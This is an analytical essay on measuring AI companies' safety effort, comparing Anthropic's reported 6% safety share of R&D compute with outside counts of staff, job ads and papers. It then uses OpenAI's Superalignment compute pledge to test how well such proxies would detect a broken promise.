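Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) during one week in July 2026. Frontier companies rarely release such direct figures, so this one is a useful check on the outside counts. But it can't confirm or refute most of them, because they measure people, job advertisements or papers, and safety's share of these can differ greatly from its share of compute.

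### One week of compute at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, estimates that safety work used 6% of the company's AI research compute. It also proposes that companies measure how much of their R&D is done by AI alone, how well people oversee AI agents, and how compute is divided. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the 6% covers 13–20 July. AI-driven R&D took about 12% of R&D compute in the same week. The two figures may overlap, since AI agents can also run safety experiments.

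Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can check how many hours a chip ran, but it is harder to check what those hours were for. Anthropic decided for itself which work counted as safety, and EconoTimes doesn't report what criteria it used.

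Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of R&D compute that week, 60 of them for safety, and that 20 of those 60 also made its models more capable. Dean and Larsen, who count all such mixed work as capabilities research, would put the safety share at 4%. Now suppose another 40 of the 1,000 units went to training with human feedback, which Anthropic did not count as safety work. Someone who does count it would put the share at 10%.

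A single week may also be unusual. If safety research uses 60 units every week and other research normally uses 940, the safety share is 6%. If other research drops to 540 units when a large training run ends, the share rises to 10%, even though safety research hasn't changed. Anthropic describes the figures as a snapshot and expects them to shift if companies agree to slow down AI development together.

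The 6% is also a share of R&D compute only, which leaves out the chips that serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's invented account, R&D with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4% of all compute and all R&D together takes 68%, so the same work is 5.9% of R&D compute. If Anthropic divided its compute like this, saying that it uses 6% of its compute for safety would overstate the share by about half. But the R&D figure would also miss the filters that check customers' conversations for misuse, which take another 4% of all compute in the invented account.

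### Could an outsider check the 6%?

The audited accounts that Dean and Larsen propose could appear every two weeks, for example. Each would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as having little effect on capabilities, so readers could judge the classification themselves. They think further safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could be about as large as the safety share. Such an audit could detect a company moving a third of its compute from capabilities to safety, but it couldn't reliably distinguish a safety share of 4% from one of 8%.

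An evaluator who sees the evidence may not be free to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit, found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

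Companies should find it easier to publish safety's share of compute than that kind of evidence, because a single percentage gives competitors little help. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measurements like these. If the evaluators confirmed the 6%, outsiders could rely less on the company's word, though they would still need to know how it defined safety work.

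### Staff and spending in Anthropic's share-sale filing

A company must file a detailed account of its business before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The filing is a good source for Anthropic's total staff because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports from the filing that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The article gives no figure for research staff or safety staff, so its total is not enough to work out a safety share.

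The filing also includes a figure missing from outside estimates of spending. Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses in 2025. EconoTimes reports that the company's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, 486% more than a year earlier, which implies about $540 million for the first half of 2025.

Personnel costs therefore rose almost sixfold in a year, while Revelio Labs estimates that the workforce grew about two and a half times. Stock-based pay accounts for $1.9 billion of the increase, and its cost depends on the value of the shares as well as the number of people who receive them. The cost of Anthropic's safety staff, if the company published it, could therefore rise steeply in a year when it hired hardly anyone to work on safety.

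Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the same six months, nearly three times as much as staff. Safety's share of spending would therefore be closer to its share of compute than to its share of staff. For example, if R&D accounted for half of each cost, and safety received 6% of R&D compute and 10% of R&D pay, safety would receive about 7% of R&D spending.

*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to an immense number of questions. The percentage is a poor measure of safety effort. Safeguards are supposed to prevent such misuse, but a company that hired more investigators would probably catch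 more violations and report a higher percentage.

Companies also write their disclosures for particular readers. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, because it wants to look as normal as possible to investors. A company writing a post about slowing AI development probably has an incentive to emphasize both. In either kind of document, a company could choose the safety figure that suits it best from several accurate ones.

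### The released figures beside the outside estimates

Other companies have released much less. The Future of Life Institute's survey produced only one staff number, Z.ai's "10+". OpenAI's figure for its Mission Alignment team may not describe safety staff at all.

| Company | Figure | What it measures | Date | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% | Safety's share of R&D compute | 13–20 July 2026 | The company |
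| Anthropic | About 5,300 | All employees | 30 September 2026 | The company |
| Anthropic | 4,747 | All employees | Second quarter of 2026 | Revelio Labs |
| Anthropic | 40 | Technical safety staff (FTEs) | September 2025 | McAleese |
| Anthropic | 4%, 15% or 21% | Safety's share of open roles, by three definitions | May 2026 | *What frontier AI labs are actually building* |
| Anthropic | 20 | Papers on extreme risks, with no total for comparison | 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
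| OpenAI | 6 or 7 | Members of the Mission Alignment team | February 2026 | The company |
| OpenAI | 25 | Technical and governance safety staff (FTEs) | September 2025 | McAleese |
| OpenAI | About 200 | Safety staff, undefined | 2026 | Mentat |
| Z.ai | "10+" | Product-safety staff | 2026 | The company |
| Four companies | 3.4% | Safety staff as a share of all employees | March 2026 | Olson |

In the table, only the two figures for Anthropic's total workforce measure the same thing. None of the company figures on safety has an outside estimate with the same unit and total.

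### How 10% of researchers can use 5% of the compute

To compare a share of compute with a share of people, somebody has to assume how much compute each person uses. Suppose 10% of a company's researchers work on safety, and each uses half as much compute as a researcher who doesn't. With 100 researchers, the 10 safety researchers use 5 units and the other 90 use 90 units, so safety takes 5 out of 95, or 5.3%. In general:

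safety share of compute = s × k / (s × k + 1 − s)

Here, s is the share of researchers who work on safety, and k is the average compute per safety researcher divided by the average for other researchers. In the example, s is 0.1 and k is 0.5.

The earlier example of a company that publishes half of its safety papers and 5% of its others shows how far apart the shares can be. It has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety. Suppose it also has 1,500 employees outside research, its safety researchers use half as much compute as the others, and it uses as much compute to serve customers as it does for R&D:

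| Quantity | Safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute (units) | 50 | 1,900 | 2.6% |
| All employees | 100 | 2,500 | 4% |
| R&D compute (units) | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| Researchers | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Published papers | 50 | 95 | 53% |

Every figure is correct, and the largest is twenty times the smallest.

The formula also works backwards. If c is safety's share of compute, its share of researchers is c / (c + k × (1 − c)). The table below applies this to Anthropic's 6%. It assumes that the company has 2,000 researchers, a number chosen only to make the results easier to picture:

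| Compute per safety researcher, relative to others | Share of researchers who work on safety | Number out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 20% | About 410 |
| Half | 11% | About 230 |
| The same | 6% | 120 |
| Double | 3% | About 60 |

The true ratio is probably below one. Pretraining a new model takes an enormous amount of compute, and the company would normally count it as capabilities work. Many safety researchers study existing models, which takes much less compute, and a few do theory that needs hardly any. But some safety methods involve training many models or running large numbers of agents, so the ratio could be above one. If it is below one, more than 6% of Anthropic's researchers work on safety.

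A low ratio could mean that the company gives its safety teams too little compute, or that their work doesn't need much. The 6% figure is consistent with either explanation. Data on how often safety researchers ask for compute and are refused would help show which is right.

The dates of the figures matter too, because staff numbers and compute are both growing quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $4.5 billion a quarter on average in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. If R&D's share of that spending stayed the same and safety stayed at 6% of R&D, spending on safety compute would have roughly doubled.

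### Which outside estimates hold up

The filing supports Revelio Labs' estimate of Anthropic's workforce. If the company had kept adding about 235 people a month after June, it would have had about 5,450 employees at the end of September, within 3% of the reported total. Profile data therefore seem good enough to estimate a company's total headcount, even one growing this fast, but not necessarily the size of its safety teams.

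The filing also provides a rough check on the number of advertised jobs. The May 2026 website's figures imply about 440 open roles at Anthropic, while the company gained an average of about 210 employees a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If each advertisement led to one hire and nobody left, a typical role would have been open for about two months. That is plausible, so the total is at least of the right order of magnitude. The filing doesn't help choose between the website's three safety shares.

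The filing clearly contradicts only one outside figure, Intelligibberish's 2026 claim that Anthropic had about 1,500 employees. At a steady rate of growth, the company would have passed that number around mid-2025.

McAleese's estimate of 40 technical safety staff looks too low for Anthropic in mid-2026, but the compute figure doesn't rule it out. If only 40 of 2,000 researchers worked on safety, each would have had to use about three times as much compute as other researchers. More likely, the team had grown since September 2025, McAleese had missed people, or Anthropic counted a wider range of work as safety.

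Olson's 3.4% is compatible with the compute figure, but only because the assumptions allow such a wide range. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees in July, the 120 to 230 safety researchers in the middle rows of the table would be 2.4% to 4.6% of its staff. Olson's figure is also an average for four companies.

The counts of papers remain untested. Finke found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications had fallen, but compute data from a single week can't show a trend. A second estimate for a later week, using the same definition of safety work, would at least show whether safety's share of compute was falling too. The Future of Life Institute's ranking of the companies can't be checked either without comparable figures from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

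Epoch AI's analysis of job advertisements has no safety category, so it can't be compared with the share of compute used for safety. A count of Anthropic's research staff could be compared with the 12% of open roles that were in research, and would also replace the guess of 2,000 researchers in the calculation above.

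## Would these proxies have detected a broken pledge?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that a fifth of the compute it had secured would go to research on controlling AI smarter than people. By May 2024 it had dissolved the team leading that research, and insiders said the team had never received anything close to that amount. Counts of papers and job advertisements would have suggested that OpenAI was keeping its promise. A count of staff would have shown that something was wrong, but not that the problem was compute.

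### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), a post announcing a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI wanted to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, within four years. It promised this work a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", spread "over the next four years".

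News outlets immediately disagreed about what the 20% was a share of. The Decoder took it to be the computing power OpenAI had already secured, while the South China Morning Post wrote of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. The phrase "to date" in the pledge favours the first reading.

The timetable was unclear even inside the company. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year, and its total compute then doubled every year. The promise could mean any of these amounts:

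| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of it every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of it, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of all compute, including later purchases | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

A team that used one unit in the first year would be on schedule if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, but far behind on any other reading of the pledge. The four years run until July 2027, so on the most lenient reading it is too early to say that OpenAI has broken its promise.

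It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI announced the team and the compute together at the start of the post, which suggests that the compute was for the team. But the post also calls the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and says the company expects "many teams to contribute", so work on superintelligence elsewhere in the company could count too. Work on making ChatGPT safer probably couldn't, because OpenAI described it as existing work that the new team would add to.

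### Recruitment, a paper and grants in 2023

The post invited research engineers and research scientists to apply, including people who had never worked on alignment. Anyone counting safety vacancies that month would probably have seen a rise and taken it as a sign that OpenAI was serious. The company may well have been serious, but a company would place the same advertisements whether it planned to give the new staff a fifth of its compute or a fiftieth.

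A count of staff by team name would have jumped from zero. Much of that jump was relabelling: AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reports Leike as saying that most of the previous alignment team had joined the new one. Suppose a company renames an alignment team of 15 and adds 10 people, 6 of them from its other teams. The count under the new name rises by 25, but only 10 more people work on alignment, and only 4 of those are new hires.

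In December 2023 the team released a paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. The team also had a research grant programme, according to OODA Loop. Both contributed to the field, but a company can give grant money to outsiders while refusing its own researchers the chips they ask for.

The paper count would have been the most misleading proxy. In the Future of Life Institute's count, OpenAI had 2 papers in 2023 and ranked first with 12 in 2024, the year it dissolved the team. The count could keep rising while the team's position got worse because papers often appear months after the work behind them, and other teams at OpenAI wrote some of the papers counted.

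### The departures and the end of the team

The first warning would have appeared in staff profiles. According to Fortune (2024), William Saunders left early in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left in April, and OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. Besides these two, Fortune counted at least six safety researchers who had left various teams in the preceding months, for a total of at least eight. If OpenAI had 60 safety staff and normally lost 12% of them a year, it would lose about two in four months.

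Somebody who noticed this could reasonably have concluded that safety staff were unhappy, but not that they lacked compute. Kokotajlo, for example, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle human-level AI responsibly, which is a much broader complaint.

On 17 May OpenAI confirmed that the team no longer existed. It said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The company reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained. A count by team name would therefore have fallen from about 25 to zero that day, but tracking the same people by name would have shown barely any change.

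The second count is fairer to OpenAI, at least at first. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for putting these researchers among their colleagues, but he also thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would prioritize safety enough. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that more safety researchers left over the summer, which a count by name would also have detected.

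The careers page would again have been reassuring. The alignment researcher advertisement that FirstIn found in August 2026 was two years old, so OpenAI had posted it about three months after dissolving the team.

The table gives the conclusion that somebody would probably have drawn from each count, using only public information:

| Date | Public event | Papers | Advertisements | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
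| July 2023 | Launch and recruitment | Too early to judge | Kept | Kept |
| December 2023 | Paper on controlling a stronger model | Kept | Little new information | Little new information |
| January to mid-May 2024 | Researchers and both leaders leave | Kept | Little new information | In doubt |
| 17 May 2024 | OpenAI confirms the team's end | Kept | Little new information | Broken by team name, in doubt by person |
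| August 2024 | New alignment advertisement | Kept | Kept | In doubt |

### What insiders revealed

The evidence about compute came from personal accounts. On the day OpenAI confirmed the team's end, Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". Four days later, Kahn published the accounts of about six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and that its share never came close to 20%. The team could also ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its requests.

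The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then lost influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had faced it from the start. If that source was right, OpenAI was already falling short of its pledge when its announcement and recruitment drive looked most impressive from outside.

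Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have been angry about the team's treatment. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained about compute under his own name. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike publicly, thanking him and promising to keep improving safety work, with more emphasis on testing models in development.

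The first figure emerged in 2026, when, according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. The age of the hardware matters if the percentage is a share of chips. For example, if the team's chips did a third as much work as the average chip, 2% of the chips would provide about 0.7% of the compute.

Profiles could not have revealed a shortfall of this size, because the team could have had the same 25 people whether it used 20% of the research compute or 1.5%. If OpenAI had 500 researchers, the team would have made up 5% of them. Each member would then have had nearly five times as much compute as a researcher elsewhere in the company at 20%, and less than a third as much at 1.5%.

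### How the promise grew wider

In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2024), they requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a number. According to NDTV, the company replied that it would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years.

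On 1 August, in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% of compute for "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but it is considerably broader. The 2023 post committed the compute to the problem of superintelligence and treated the safety of current models as separate work.

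The broader promise may be much easier to keep. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that applied to all its other work, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units, or 17% of the total. In the example above, OpenAI has 800 units in the fourth year, so monitoring would use about 133 of them, more than the 80 units due over four years on the stricter reading of the July 2023 amount. OpenAI could therefore keep the broader promise in a single year without doing any research on superintelligence.

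Most people understood OpenAI to have promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the company's July 2023 compute, and on the available evidence it broke that promise. Only OpenAI has the records that would show whether it has broken the promise as Altman restated it.

### A better test, set up in advance

An outsider could have avoided much of this confusion by writing down the possible readings the day after the announcement, asking OpenAI which it meant, and setting a date for checking each one. An answer would have made it harder for OpenAI to adopt a wider reading a year later. If OpenAI hadn't answered, journalists could at least have called the promise vague while it was still getting favourable coverage.

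The outsider should also have saved the post, the careers page and the names of everyone on the old alignment team. With the names, the outsider could have told new hires from relabelled staff. The post matters because companies can change pledges as well as break them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach certain danger thresholds. Comparing a saved pledge with the current version takes little work and needs no classifier.

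Next, the outsider should predict how each count would differ if the pledge were kept or broken. The number of alignment papers would probably rise in both cases. A team with a fifth of OpenAI's compute would probably also publish some very large experiments and need engineers who could run them. A year of publishing only small experiments would be mild evidence that the company had broken its pledge, though it might be keeping the large ones private.

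It is better to follow one company over time before ranking several. A company's job titles and publishing habits usually change slowly, so many of the errors in its count stay roughly the same from year to year. OpenAI ranked first for papers in 2024, but that rank depended on how its competitors counted and published their research, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's promise.

Each count should also come with a range. Suppose a company has 25 safety staff by a narrow definition and 60 by a broad one. A year later it has 15 and 45. The decline is fairly convincing because both numbers fell. If they had changed to 15 and 70, the company might have moved people from research to product safeguards, and whether safety staffing rose or fell would depend on the definition.

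### When several proxies agree

Agreement between proxies is only reassuring if they could have disagreed. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to keep or break a pledge. The number of safety papers, the number of safety advertisements and the number of names on the team page each rise in 80% of cases when companies keep such pledges, and in 40% when they break them. The outsider then sees all three rise:

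| What the outsider sees | Chance if kept | Chance if broken | Resulting probability that the company kept the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proxy rises | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Three rise, each for its own reasons | 51% | 6% | 89% |
| Three rise, always together | 80% | 40% | 67% |

The formula is:

probability of kept = chance if kept / (chance if kept + chance if broken)

If the proxies are independent, the chance that all three rise is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 for a kept pledge and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 for a broken one, which makes a broken pledge look unlikely. But a company that wants to look safe may publish more, advertise more and put more names on its team page all at once. If one campaign drives all three, the second and third add no evidence beyond the first. Real proxies are usually partly independent, so the probability that the pledge was kept would be between 67% and 89%.

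The launch post, the recruitment drive, the December paper and the grants all helped OpenAI's reputation. Departures have a different bias, because people who leave in protest are more likely to speak up than contented staff. Agreement between sources with opposite biases is much stronger evidence. In early 2024, the papers suggested that OpenAI was keeping its pledge, while the departures suggested that it was not. The sensible response was to press OpenAI for its compute figures, since averaging the two would have hidden the conflict.

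A combined score can hide this kind of conflict. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+ overall but only a D+ for existential safety. An overall grade is useful for comparing companies' general practices, but it may not change if a company breaks a specific pledge. Reporting each proxy separately is better for judging a pledge.

### Which pledges outsiders can test

The usefulness of each count depends on what the company promised:

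| Pledge | Papers | Advertisements | Profiles and team pages | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 50 safety researchers | Weak check, through new authors' names | Show an attempt to hire | Best outside test | Audited staff records |
| Publish 20 safety papers a year | Direct test | None | None | The papers themselves |
| Spend $50 million on safety | None | Rough guide to pay | Rough estimate of staff costs | Accounts, or recipients of grants |
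| Give safety 20% of compute | A minimum, if papers report the compute they used | None | None | Audited compute records |

A hiring pledge needs a list of safety staff at the start and a rule for counting transfers. Otherwise, a company could move 50 product engineers into a safety team and claim to have kept the pledge. A publication pledge is the easiest kind to check, but also the easiest to meet, because papers with little substance would count. The Superalignment post included a plan to share the results broadly, but it gave no number or date, so one paper was arguably enough.

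A company's payments to other organizations are easier to check than its spending on its own staff, because an outside recipient can confirm them. The $7.5 million that OpenAI committed to independent alignment research, for example, went to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund, or the charity that helps administer the grant, could confirm that the money arrived.

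Outsiders need the company's cooperation to check compute. Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 is a start, but checking a four-year pledge requires regular figures based on one definition. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company began letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from the inside. An assessor who could also see the quarterly compute budgets could directly check a promise like the one from 2023, as long as the company had first said what the 20% was a share of.
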